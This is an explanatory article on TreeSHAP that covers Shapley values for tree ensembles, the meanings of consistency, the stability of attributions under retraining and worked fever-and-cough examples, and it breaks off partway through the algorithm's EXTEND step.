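# TreeSHAP: exact Shapley values for tree ensembles, and how they change when the model is retrained

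## Shapley values, tree ensembles and three meanings of consistency

TreeSHAP is an algorithm that explains the predictions of decision trees and of models made up of many trees, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. For each prediction, it assigns every input feature a number, and the numbers add up to the prediction minus the model's average prediction. If a random forest puts a loan applicant's risk of default at 14% and its average prediction is 9%, TreeSHAP divides the five percentage points between income, existing debts and the forest's other features. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced the algorithm in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, and the boosting libraries XGBoost and LightGBM incorporated their code. Explanations of this kind are now common for boosted trees and forests (*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, 2026).

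TreeSHAP's Shapley values are exact, but only for one fitted model. An analyst who retrains the model on slightly different rows, or with another random seed, gets different trees. The exact Shapley values for the new trees can rank a different feature first, even though the two models predict equally well.

### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree sorts rows of data by a series of yes-or-no questions. Each internal node has a split, which consists of a feature and a threshold, such as systolic blood pressure and 125. Rows at or below the threshold go left and rows above it go right, until every row reaches a leaf. Each leaf holds a number, the tree's prediction for all rows that land there. Training builds the tree from the top down. At each node, the program tries the available features and thresholds, keeps the split that most reduces the error on the training rows at that node,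 and then repeats the process for the two resulting groups. In an ordinary regression tree, the leaf value is the mean outcome of the training rows in the leaf.

The cover of a node is the number of training rows that reach it. If 1,000 rows reach a node and 700 of them go left, the node has a cover of 1,000 and its children have covers of 700 and 300. One version of TreeSHAP uses the covers, although predicting a new row does not require them.

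A random forest averages the predictions of many independently trained trees. Each tree is fit to its own bootstrap sample, a set of rows drawn with replacement from the training data.

Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence. The first tree fits the outcome, and each later tree fits the errors left by the trees before it. In the notation of *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), the model is a sum of $T$ trees, $f = \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$, and tree $h_t$ fits the residuals $r_t = y - \sum_{s<t} h_s(x)$, where $y$ is the outcome. The order matters because later trees fit only what the earlier ones have not captured. *XGBoost* (2016), the paper behind the best-known boosting library, likewise defines the final prediction as the sum of the individual trees' predictions.

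These sums can have thousands of terms. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) modeled the mortality of 14,407 people from 79 features with 6,765 boosted trees, each at most four splits deep. One tree of that size is easy to read, but nobody can read all 6,765, so people want a summary by feature.

### The Shapley value

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 in cooperative game theory as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains them with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose Ann alone would earn the company 10, Bob alone 20, and the two together 50. Ann adds 10 if she arrives first and 30 if she arrives after Bob, so her Shapley value is the average, 20. Bob adds 20 if he arrives first and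 40 if he arrives after Ann, so his is 30. The two values add up to the full 50.

With more players the rule is the same, an average over all orders of arrival:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ players. $S$ runs over every set of players without player $i$, including the empty set, and $|S|$ is the size of that set. The function $v$ gives the payoff a set of players achieves, so the bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two single-player sets and 1/3 for the pair, which add up to one.

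Shapley proved that no other rule has all of the following four properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff of the full set minus the payoff of the empty set. The SHAP papers use the name local accuracy for this.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same contribution to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if the payoffs of a game are a weighted sum of the payoffs of two other games, each player's value is the same weighted sum of that player's values in those two games. If Ann is worth 20 in one game and 5 in another, she is worth 25 in the game that pays out both.

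The proof of uniqueness starts with a game that has value 1 if all members of some group $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. By the dummy property, players outside $T$ get 0, and by symmetry and efficiency, each member of $T$ gets $1/|T|$. Any game in which the empty set has value 0 is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its Shapley values.

Linearity also makes ensembles manageable. A boosted model is a sum of trees and a forest is an average of trees, so a feature's SHAP value in the ensemble is the sum, or the average, of its SHAP values in the single trees. TreeSHAP can therefore work through the trees one at a time and combine the results, which remain exact. For classifiers, boosted trees usually add up to a score on the log-odds scale, and the SHAP values then divide this score rather than the probability computed from it.

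### What the model outputs when a feature is unknown

In the company example, somebody could in principle observe the profit on a day when Bob stays at home. But a model needs a value for every feature, so it has no natural output for an applicant whose income is unknown. Chen and colleagues write that a machine learning model is not a coalitional game until someone has defined what the absence of a feature means. The value function is that definition. It fixes $v(S)$, the output that the model is taken to give when only the features in $S$ are known.

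The value that stands in for an unknown feature can change the Shapley values even when the model and the prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$, at the input (1, 1), where the prediction is 1. If 0 stands in for either feature when it is unknown, the output is 0 unless both features are known, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. If 1 stands in for the first feature instead, and 0 still stands in for the second, the output is 1 whenever the second feature is known and 0 otherwise. The second feature then gets a Shapley value of 1 and the first gets 0.

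Practical value functions average over many stand-in values for the unknown features instead of picking one. TreeSHAP has two versions. Path-dependent TreeSHAP follows both branches of a split on an unknown feature and weights them by cover. Interventional TreeSHAP fills in the unknown features from a set of background rows, regardless of the known features' values. In both versions, $v$ of the empty set is an average prediction, so the SHAP values add up to the prediction minus that average.

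### One prediction and many

A SHAP value belongs to one feature, one row and one model. It has a sign: the same blood pressure feature may raise the predicted risk of one patient and lower that of another. For a statement about the model as a whole, analysts usually take the mean absolute SHAP value over a set of rows,

$$\bar I_j(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}(f)\bigr|,$$

where $\phi_j^{(i)}(f)$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ for row $i$ under model $f$, and $n$ is the number of rows. This is the global importance of the feature. Without the absolute value, positive and negative effects would cancel.

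Global importance is an average, so it can hide large effects on individuals. In the mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues found that some medical measurements with low global importance had very large effects on the predictions for a few people whose values were far out of range. Retraining can also change the explanation for an individual while the global ranking stays stable. Most studies of stability are about the global ranking, so applying their results to single predictions requires further evidence.

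### What changes at retraining

"Retraining" covers several changes that are worth keeping apart.

- The rows. New data may have come in, or the analyst may have drawn a bootstrap sample to imitate a fresh data set.
- The random seed. It matters wherever training involves chance. In a kidney disease model from *Explainable AI for Trees*, boosting used only 30% of the rows and 15% of the features at a time, and another seed means other draws.
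- The splits. When two features carry nearly the same information, tiny numerical differences settle which one a node uses, as Caraker and colleagues point out.
- The leaf values. Even if every split survives, the means in the leaves shift with the rows, and in boosting the shift passes into the residuals for all later trees.
- The covers. These can move while the model's output stays the same for every input, and path-dependent SHAP values move with them.
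- The background data. An analyst who takes new background rows along with the new training set changes the interventional SHAP values even where the model has not changed.

The analyst varies the training rows and the seed, and the splits, leaf values and covers change as a result. The background data and the rows averaged over to get global importance belong to the explanation, not the model, so the analyst can hold both fixed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how to isolate the effect of the seed by training 25 XGBoost models on identical data with 25 different seeds, then computing all their importances on the same test set. A study that redraws the test set each time also measures variation due to the test set, so its stability figures will tend to look worse.

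Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, recommend treating the trained model as a random variable. They separate the uncertainty that comes from fitting the model from the uncertainty in computing the explanation afterwards. In one simulation, the outcome did not depend on the first of ten features. They fitted a random forest to 100 rows and plotted its average prediction against that feature, then did the same for ten new samples with ten new forests. The curves varied from forest to forest, and a single curve could easily have been mistaken for a real effect. TreeSHAP computes Shapley values exactly, which removes the error of estimating them from a sample of feature sets but not the variation from fitting the model.

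### The Rashomon set

Why can the explanation change so much while the accuracy does not? The statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the fact that many different models may describe the same data about equally well. It refers to Akira Kurosawa's film of 1950, in which four witnesses tell four stories about one encounter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the idea into a definition. Given a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, the Rashomon set is

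$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f,Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}},Z) + \epsilon\},$$

that is, all the models whose expected loss $L$ on data $Z$ from the population is at most $\epsilon$ worse than that of the reference. They then asked how little and how much a model in the set can rely on a feature. Their measure is the factor by which the loss grows when one scrambles the feature, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means that the loss doubles. They report the lowest and the highest value in the set in place of a single number.

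A feature's importance can vary widely among near-optimal models. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares near-optimal single trees with a mixed set of models that included, on one task, 178 XGBoost models, 66 neural networks and 33 single trees. For one feature, most of the single trees had a scaled importance close to zero or close to one, while most models in the mixed set had values between 0.25 and 0.6. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes the most common precaution: estimating the whole set of near-optimal models and studying how importance varies across it.

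Retraining finds only the members of the Rashomon set that one training procedure tends to produce. It rarely or never finds others that predict just as well. If ten retrained models agree on a feature ranking, the procedure is stable, but another model that predicts equally well may still rank the features differently.

### Three questions in one word

People who ask whether SHAP values are consistent may have any of three questions in mind.

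In the SHAP literature, consistency is a property of the attribution rule. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee stated it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP. If, at the same input, a feature's marginal contribution to every set of known features is at least as large in a second model as in the first, then its attribution in the second model must not be smaller. SHAP values have this property because the Shapley formula adds up marginal contributions with positive weights. The condition is demanding, though, and the property does not imply that attributions stay the same after retraining. If a retrained model relies less on income and more on debts, its attributions should change.

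In statistics, an estimate is consistent if it converges to a fixed quantity as the data grow. For SHAP values, the meaning depends on which data and which quantity are involved. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) deals with methods that estimate the Shapley values of a fixed model from randomly chosen feature sets. These estimates converge to the model's exact values as the number of sampled sets increases. TreeSHAP doesn't need this convergence because it computes the exact values directly. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) instead aims to estimate the SHAP values of the true regression function $\mu_0(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, the average outcome among all cases with features $x$. Computing a fitted ensemble's SHAP values exactly does not establish whether they approach those of $\mu_0$ as the training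 set grows.

The third meaning of consistency is stability under retraining, probably the one that most users care about. The usual measure is the Spearman rank correlation between the feature importances of two retrained models, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. Another measure, for two given features, is the flip rate, the share of pairs of models that rank them in opposite orders. If a fraction $p$ of many retrained models ranks the first feature higher, the flip rate is $2p(1-p)$. This is 18% when nine models in ten have the same order, and it peaks at 50% when the models are evenly split. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68%, which they consider a lower bound because the survey had little power to detect rarer flips.

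Which kind of consistency matters depends on how the Shapley values are used. A lender who has to tell an applicant why the current model refused the loan needs that model's values. Other models that training could have produced are irrelevant, at least until the lender retrains. A medical researcher who wants to learn which measurements are associated with a disease needs values that converge to a property of the population.

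One kind of consistency does not imply the others. A program that always ranked features alphabetically would have a perfect rank correlation under retraining, but its ranking would contain no information about the model. Convergence does not guarantee a stable ranking either. If two features have exactly the same importance in the population, their estimated importances can both converge to that value and still swap ranks at every retraining, however large the sample.

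## The fever-and-cough trees: what the consistency property guarantees

Lundberg, Erion and Lee based much of their 2018 case for SHAP on two small decision trees. Both trees predict a patient's risk score for a disease from two yes-or-no features, fever and cough. Model A outputs 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B adds 10 to that output whenever the patient has a cough, so it outputs 90 for both symptoms, 10 for a cough alone and 0 without a cough. Lundberg and colleagues assume that each of the four leaves holds the same number of training rows and that the trees fit those rows perfectly. The average prediction is then 20 in Model A and 25 in Model B.

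Cough matters more in Model B, so an attribution method should not give it a lower score there, but several methods widely used at the time did.

### One patient, two explanations

Take a patient with both symptoms. Averaging over the rows for any unknown feature gives these value functions:

| Known features | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 25 |
| Fever | 40 | 45 |
| Cough | 40 | 50 |
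| Both | 80 | 90 |

Half of the patients with a fever also have a cough, so when only the fever is known, Model A's expected output is 40, the average of 0 and 80.

Fever and cough can become known in either order. In Model A, fever adds 20 if it comes first (from 20 to 40) and 40 if it comes second (from 40 to 80), so its SHAP value is 30. Cough also gets 30, and together they account for the 60 points between the average and the prediction. In Model B, fever still adds 20 or 40, so its SHAP value stays at 30. Cough adds 25 or 45, so its SHAP value rises to 35.

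The older method comes from a 2014 blog post by Ando Saabas. It follows the patient's path from the root of the tree to a leaf and credits the change in the average prediction at each split to the feature used there. A Python package, listed on PyPI as *Package for interpreting scikit-learn's tree based model predictions*, implements the method and writes every prediction as a bias term plus one contribution per feature. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which has the first version of the two-tree example, reports that XGBoost also used the method for single predictions in 2017.

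Model A splits on fever first. The average prediction rises from 20 to 40 at the fever split and then to 80 at the cough split, so the Saabas values are 20 for fever and 40 for cough. Model B splits on cough first. Its average prediction rises from 25 to 50 at the cough split and then to 90 at the fever split, so the values are 25 for cough and 40 for fever. Cough's value drops from 40 to 25 even though Model B relies on cough more. Fever's value doubles, although the extra ten points have nothing to do with fever. The values add up to the correct total in both models, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem.

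The order of the splits changed because training puts the split that most lowers the mean squared error at the top. In Model B, splitting on cough first lowers the error by 625, and splitting on fever first lowers it by only 400. In Model A, either choice lowers it by 400, so the root could equally have been cough. The Saabas values would then have been 40 for fever and 20 for cough, with the same predictions.

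Longer paths make the bias worse. Suppose a model outputs 80 only if three independent symptoms are all present, each in half of the patients. For a patient with all three, the average outputs along the path are 10, 20, 40 and 80, so the Saabas values are 10, 20 and 40 from the top split to the bottom. SHAP gives each symptom 23⅓. In their 2019 follow-up, Lundberg and colleagues call this bias particularly troubling because the features near the root are probably the most important.

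### Gain, split count and permutation importance

Most users of tree ensembles look at global scores rather than explanations of single predictions. Three such scores were common, and two of them violate consistency on the fever-and-cough trees.

Gain is the total reduction in training error from all splits on a feature. It was the default importance measure in XGBoost, scikit-learn and the R package gbm. In Model A, the fever split at the root reduces the mean squared error by 400, and the cough splits below it remove the remaining 800. In Model B, the cough split at the root removes 625 and the fever splits below it remove 800. Cough's gain therefore falls from 800 to 625. Gain measures the change in error at each split, and Saabas values measure the change in the average output, but they have the same flaw because both consider only the order of splits that the tree uses.

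Split count is the number of times the trees split on a feature. Each of the two trees has one split at the root and two below it, so the count for cough falls from two to one.

Permutation importance is the increase in error after shuffling a feature's values among the rows. Shuffling the cough column gives half the patients the wrong value. In Model A, a wrong value changes the output by 80 for patients with a fever and has no effect for the others, which raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1,600. In Model B, a wrong value changes the output by 90 with a fever and by 10 without one, which raises the error to 2,050. Shuffling the fever column raises the error to 1,600 in both models. The score depends only on the model's outputs, so it isn't affected by which feature is at the root.

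| Measure | Fever in A | Cough in A | Fever in B | Cough in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value, both symptoms | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Saabas value, both symptoms | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |

Permutation importance, however, cannot explain a single prediction, and it may be weak where features matter mainly in combination. Lundberg and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets with 200 features, some of which affected the outcome through three-way interactions. Ranking features by mean absolute SHAP value identified more of these than ranking by gain or permutation did, both for single trees and for ensembles of ten. They suggest that SHAP did better than gain because it is consistent, but the two measures also differ in other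 ways, and the simulation does not separate the effects.

### The property and its proof

To state the consistency property formally, let $v$ and $v'$ be the value functions of two models at the same input. If

$$v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S) \;\ge\; v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\},$$

then feature $i$ must get at least as large an attribution in the second model, $\phi_i(v') \ge \phi_i(v)$.

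For Shapley values the proof takes one subtraction. Write $w_S = |S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!/d!$ for the weight of the set $S$ in the Shapley formula. Then

$$\phi_i(v') - \phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_S \Bigl( \bigl[v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S)\bigr] - \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr] \Bigr).$$

The weights are all positive and, by assumption, none of the terms in the large parentheses is negative, so the sum cannot be negative. The weights also add up to one, so the change in a SHAP value is a weighted average of the changes in the feature's marginal contributions. Cough's contributions both rise by 5 between Model A and Model B (from 20 to 25 and from 40 to 45), so its SHAP value rises by 5. Fever's contributions don't change, so the condition holds in both directions and fever's value must stay the same. Its Saabas value changes, so the Saabas values break the rule for fever as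 well as for cough.

The consistency property applies to signed values. For a patient with a fever but no cough, the missing cough lowers the prediction, and it lowers it more in Model B. Cough's SHAP value for this patient therefore goes from −30 to −35, as consistency requires. Global importance averages absolute values, so the proof does not automatically extend to it. When a SHAP value rises from −10 to −5, for example, its absolute value falls. Lundberg and colleagues write that the global average keeps the theoretical guarantees of SHAP values. That claim seems too strong, although the average does rank Model B's features correctly.

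Lundberg and his coauthors also argue that without consistency, comparing the scores of different features is meaningless. Strictly, the property concerns one feature in two models. A comparison of features $i$ and $j$ within one model needs a slightly different formula, which also follows from the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr].$$

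If adding feature $i$ to any set that contains neither $i$ nor $j$ always gives at least as high an output as adding feature $j$, then $i$ gets at least as high a value as $j$. In Model B, the only such set is the empty one. Adding cough to it gives 50 and adding fever gives 45, a difference of 5 in favor of cough.

### Whether one order is enough

Game theorists call the consistency property strong monotonicity. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that has this property along with efficiency and symmetry. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* left symmetry out of its version of the theorem, on the grounds that consistency implies it. Van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), showed with a counterexample that it does not. The counterexample is a rule that uses the same order of features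 for every model and gives each feature its marginal contribution in that order. If fever comes before cough, the rule gives fever 20 and cough 40 in Model A, and 20 and 45 in Model B. The values add up correctly, and cough's score rises as consistency requires. But fever and cough are interchangeable in Model A, so their unequal scores there violate symmetry.

The Saabas method seems to be inconsistent because the order in which it considers features changes with the tree. Lundberg and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the failure to average over all orders, but a rule that always uses the same single order is consistent without averaging. Averaging over all orders solves the problem and also treats the features equally.

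Saabas values can also approach SHAP values if the trees split on features in enough different orders. Lundberg and colleagues prove that the two are equal for yes-or-no features in an infinite ensemble of fully grown trees with random splits, because every order then appears equally often. In their benchmarks, Saabas values also came closer to SHAP values as the number of trees grew. But the theorem does not guarantee that Saabas values are consistent for real ensembles, because these are finite and their training favors some features for the top splits.

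### The user study

Lundberg and colleagues also tested whether the equal split in Model A matches what people would choose. They showed the tree to 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk who were not selected for knowledge of machine learning. They told the participants that a fever and a cough had raised a person's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The participants' answers agreed better with SHAP's 30 and 30 than with the Saabas method's 20 and 40.

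This study is weak evidence for SHAP and no evidence for consistency. The participants saw only Model A, and consistency is about what happens when a model changes. Fever and cough play the same part in Model A, so any rule that treats interchangeable features equally would have given 30 to each. The researchers also supplied the starting point of 20, so the study did not test whether people find the average prediction a natural baseline.

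In the broader 2019 follow-up, 33 people explained three cases for each of four small models, which combined fever and cough in different ways and ignored a third symptom, headache. Shapley-based methods agreed with the consensus answer in all 12 scenarios, while the Saabas method differed clearly in several. However, fever and cough were interchangeable in all four models, so no participant had to judge a change like the one from Model A to Model B, in which one symptom gains weight and the other doesn't.

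### Limits of the guarantee

The condition in the consistency property has to hold for every set of the other features. There are only two such sets in a model with two features, but there are $2^{78}$, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$, in the mortality model, which has 79. Retraining will usually raise some of a feature's contributions and lower others, and then the property implies nothing about how its SHAP value changes. For example, if cough's contributions in Model A changed from 20 and 40 to 25 and 35, its SHAP value would still be 30.

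The consistency property also does not limit how far apart two retrained models can be. Suppose the true risk follows Model A, but noise in the training data adds a spurious ten points for one of the symptoms. One training sample yields Model B, with SHAP values of 30 for fever and 35 for cough. Another yields its mirror image, where the ten points go to fever, and the ranking reverses, with 35 for fever and 30 for cough. Both explanations are exact, and a consistent method cannot give cough a lower value in Model B than in the mirror image, because all of cough's contributions are larger in Model B.

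The guarantee also assumes that the value function has already been chosen. Instead of the interventional value function, one could average only over cases that match the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent. They agree in the example because the four leaves have equal numbers of rows, which makes fever and cough independent. Suppose the data for Model A also include a headache column that the model ignores but that always has the same value as fever. The interventional value function gives headache 0 and leaves fever and cough at 30 each. Averaging over matching cases makes headache as informative as fever, and the values become 13⅓ for headache, 13⅓ for fever and 33⅓ for cough. Both sets of values are Shapley values, and both rules have the consistency property.

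*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) extends the point to stability: SHAP inherits all its stability properties from the value function, and features that become redundant need not receive equal SHAP values. For path-dependent TreeSHAP, the value function depends on the tree's layout as well as its outputs, so two trees with identical predictions can define different games.

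## TreeSHAP step by step on a three-leaf tree

With two features, one can write down a model's output for all four sets of known features and average the differences by hand, but with 79 features there are about $6 \times 10^{23}$ sets. Path-dependent TreeSHAP computes the exact Shapley values without evaluating every set, because each leaf's contribution depends only on the few features tested on the path to it.

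This three-leaf tree gives the same outputs as Model A, 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, but its training rows are less evenly spread. The root splits on fever. Of the 1,000 training rows, 500 have a fever and go on to a split on cough, where 400 (80%) have a cough and 100 don't. The other 500 rows go straight from the root to a leaf.

| Leaf | Training rows | Value |
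|---|---|---|
| No fever | 500 | 0 |
| Fever, no cough | 100 | 0 |
| Fever and cough | 400 | 80 |

The average prediction is 0.4 × 80 = 32. For a patient with both symptoms, the tree predicts 80, so TreeSHAP divides 48 points between fever and cough.

### One set of known features at a time

Lundberg and colleagues began with a slow method that computes the value function for one set of known features. It starts at the root. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the patient's value. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by cover. At a leaf, it returns the leaf's value. Mitchell, Frank and Holmes (2022) point out in *GPUTreeShap* that C4.5, an older tree-learning program, handles missing values in the same way.

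Suppose only the cough is known. The method comes to the fever split first and has to take both branches. The branch without fever returns 0. In the other branch, the method follows the known cough to the leaf with value 80. Half of the training rows went each way, so the result is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 80 = 40. The four sets give:

| Known features | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| Fever | 64 |
| Cough | 40 |
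| Both | 80 |

Fever adds 32 if it comes first (from 32 to 64) and 40 if it comes second (from 40 to 80), so its SHAP value is the average, 36. Cough adds 8 if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 12. The two values add up to 48, the difference between 32 and 80.

In Model A each symptom got 30. The two trees have identical outputs for every patient, and the difference comes entirely from the covers. Here 80% of the training patients with a fever also had a cough, so once the fever is known, learning about the cough changes the expected output much less.

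These values are exact for the value function that the method defines, but that function can differ from the average over cases that match the known features. The tree doesn't record how many of the 500 patients without a fever had a cough. If 100 of them did, the average output among all training patients with a cough is 400 × 80 / 500 = 64, but the method returns 40. The 2018 paper presented the method as an estimate of this matching-case average. *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, the later journal version by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, instead calls it an approximation to the interventional average. In general, it equals neither. In this example, it equals the matching-case average when only the fever is known and the interventional average when only the cough is known.

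Four letters describe the cost:

- $T$ is the number of trees.
- $L$ is the largest number of leaves in any tree.
- $D$ is the maximum depth, the number of splits on the longest path from a root to a leaf.
- $M$ is the number of features.

In the example, $T = 1$, $L = 3$, $D = 2$ and $M = 2$. A tree with $L$ leaves has $L - 1$ splits, and the method visits each node at most once, so evaluating one set of known features takes time proportional to $L$. There are $2^M$ sets and $T$ trees, so the total time is $O(TL2^M)$, meaning that it grows at most in proportion to $TL2^M$. The journal version gives $O(TLM2^M)$, where the extra factor of $M$ accounts for computing the sum separately for each feature.

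For the mortality model, whose 6,765 trees have at most 16 leaves each, the slow method would need about $6.5 \times 10^{28}$ steps for one patient. At a billion steps per second, that would take roughly two trillion years.

### One leaf at a time

A tree is also a list of rules, one for each leaf. *Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a small weather tree. One of its rules outputs a 0.7 chance of rain if the temperature is above 19 and the sky is cloudy, and 0 otherwise. Every row satisfies exactly one rule, so the tree's prediction is the sum of all the rules' outputs. By linearity, a feature's SHAP value in the tree is the sum of its SHAP values in the individual rules.

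The value function of a single rule multiplies the leaf's value by one factor for each feature on the path. If the feature is known, the factor is 1 when the patient meets the rule's condition and 0 when the patient doesn't. If the feature is unknown, the factor is the share of training rows that took the branch toward the leaf. For the leaf with value 80, the factor for an unknown fever is 0.5 and the factor for an unknown cough is 0.8. With neither known, the output is 80 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 32. With only the fever known, it is 80 × 1 × 0.8 = 64. The other two leaves have the value 0, so this leaf alone gives every output in the table.

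To write this in general, let $a$ be the leaf's value and $P$ the set of features on its path. For feature $i$, let $o_i$ be the factor if it is known and $z_i$ the factor if it is unknown. Then the leaf's value function is

$$v(S) = a \prod_{i \in P \cap S} o_i \prod_{i \in P \setminus S} z_i .$$

When feature $i$ becomes known, the only change in this product is that $o_i$ replaces $z_i$. The marginal contribution of $i$ to a set $S$ is therefore $a\,(o_i - z_i)$ times the factors of the other features. Averaging with the Shapley weights gives the leaf's contribution to the SHAP value of feature $i$:

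$$\phi_i^{\text{leaf}} = a\,(o_i - z_i) \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!} \prod_{j \in S} o_j \prod_{j \in P \setminus (S \cup \{i\})} z_j .$$

Here $k$ is the number of features in $P$, and the sum runs only over sets of features on the path, not sets of all $M$ features. A feature that isn't on the path never changes the leaf's output, so its position in an order doesn't matter. Deleting such features from a random order of all $M$ leaves a random order of the $k$ features on the path, with every order equally likely. *Fast TreeSHAP* (Yang, 2021) proves the same thing algebraically by pairing each set that lacks the irrelevant feature with the same set plus that feature. The marginal contribution of $i$ is the same for both sets, and their weights add up to the weight in a game with one feature fewer.

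For the patient with both symptoms, $o_i$ is 1 for both features. The fever's contribution is 80 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.9 = 36, where 0.9 is the average of the cough's two possible factors, 0.8 and 1. The cough's contribution is 80 × (1 − 0.8) × 0.75 = 12, where 0.75 is the average of the fever's two possible factors, 0.5 and 1. Both agree with the values from the subsets.

The same leaf also gives the explanations for all other patients, with some of the $o_i$ set to 0:

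| Patient | Prediction | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | 36 | 12 |
| Fever, no cough | 0 | 16 | −48 |
| Cough, no fever | 0 | −36 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | −16 | −16 |

Three of these patients never reach the leaf with value 80, yet their SHAP values come from it, so TreeSHAP has to visit every leaf for every patient. In the last two rows, cough has a nonzero SHAP value even though the tree doesn't check for a cough in patients without a fever. This is because, while the fever is still unknown, the cough changes the expected output from 32 to 40 if the patient has one and to 0 if not. The Saabas method follows only the patient's own path, so it would give cough a value of zero for these patients.

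Treating the leaves separately already removes most of the computation. A path has at most $D$ different features, so each leaf involves at most $2^D$ sets. In the mortality model, that is 16 sets rather than $6 \times 10^{23}$. Listing the sets is practical for shallow boosted trees, but at a depth of 16 there can be 65,536 per leaf. The rest of the algorithm avoids listing them.

### Grouping the sets by size

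In the Shapley formula, the weight of a set depends only on its size, so the algorithm can add up the products of factors for all sets of the same size and keep only the totals. For the leaf with value 80 and a patient with both symptoms, the totals (before multiplying by 80) are 0.4 for the empty set, 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 for the two sets of size one, and 1 for the full set.

Such totals are easy to update. Yu and colleagues write them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and in a slightly different form from theirs the example reads

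$$(0.5 + y)(0.8 + y) = 0.4 + 1.3\,y + y^2 .$$

Each feature on the path contributes one factor, $z_i + o_i y$, to a product. The exponent of $y$ is the number of known features, so the coefficient of $y^s$ is the total for all sets of size $s$. A path with $k$ features has $2^k$ sets, but the product has only $k + 1$ coefficients, and adding a feature takes one more multiplication.

The algorithm needs a separate running total for each set size when a path has three or more features. With two features, one total would be enough, because after setting aside the feature under study, the two remaining sets both have weight 1/2. Suppose the path to some leaf also includes a third feature, headache. Explaining headache requires averaging over the sets of fever and cough, with weights of 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single symptom and 1/3 for the pair. The result is 0.4/3 + 1.3/6 + 1/3 =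 0.683. The grand total of 2.7 alone would give only the plain average over the four sets, 2.7/4 = 0.675.

### EXTEND

EXTEND is the step that adds a feature to the path. The algorithm keeps a list with one entry per set size and calls EXTEND each time it goes down a branch. The entries are the totals just described, already multiplied by their Shapley weights. If the path so far has $k$ features and $E_s$ is the total for sets of size $s$, the entry is

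$$w_s = \frac{s!\,(k-s)!}{(k+1)!}\,E_s .$$

These are the weights for a game with $k + 1$ players, one more than the number of features on the path, so the list can be used to explain a feature that is not yet on it.

When a feature with factors $z$ and $o$ comes in, each old set gives rise to two new ones. In one of them the feature is unknown and the size stays the same. In the other it is known and the size grows by one. The new entries are

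$$w'_s = z\,w_s\,\frac{k+1-s}{k+2} + o\,w_{s-1}\,\frac{s}{k+2},$$

where entries outside the old list count as zero. The two fractions turn the old Shapley weights into those for a game with one more player.

At the root the path is empty and the list has the single entry 1. On the way to the leaf with value 80, it develops like this:

| Step | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | | |
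| Add fever ($z = 0.5$, $o = 1$) | 0.25 | 0.5 | |
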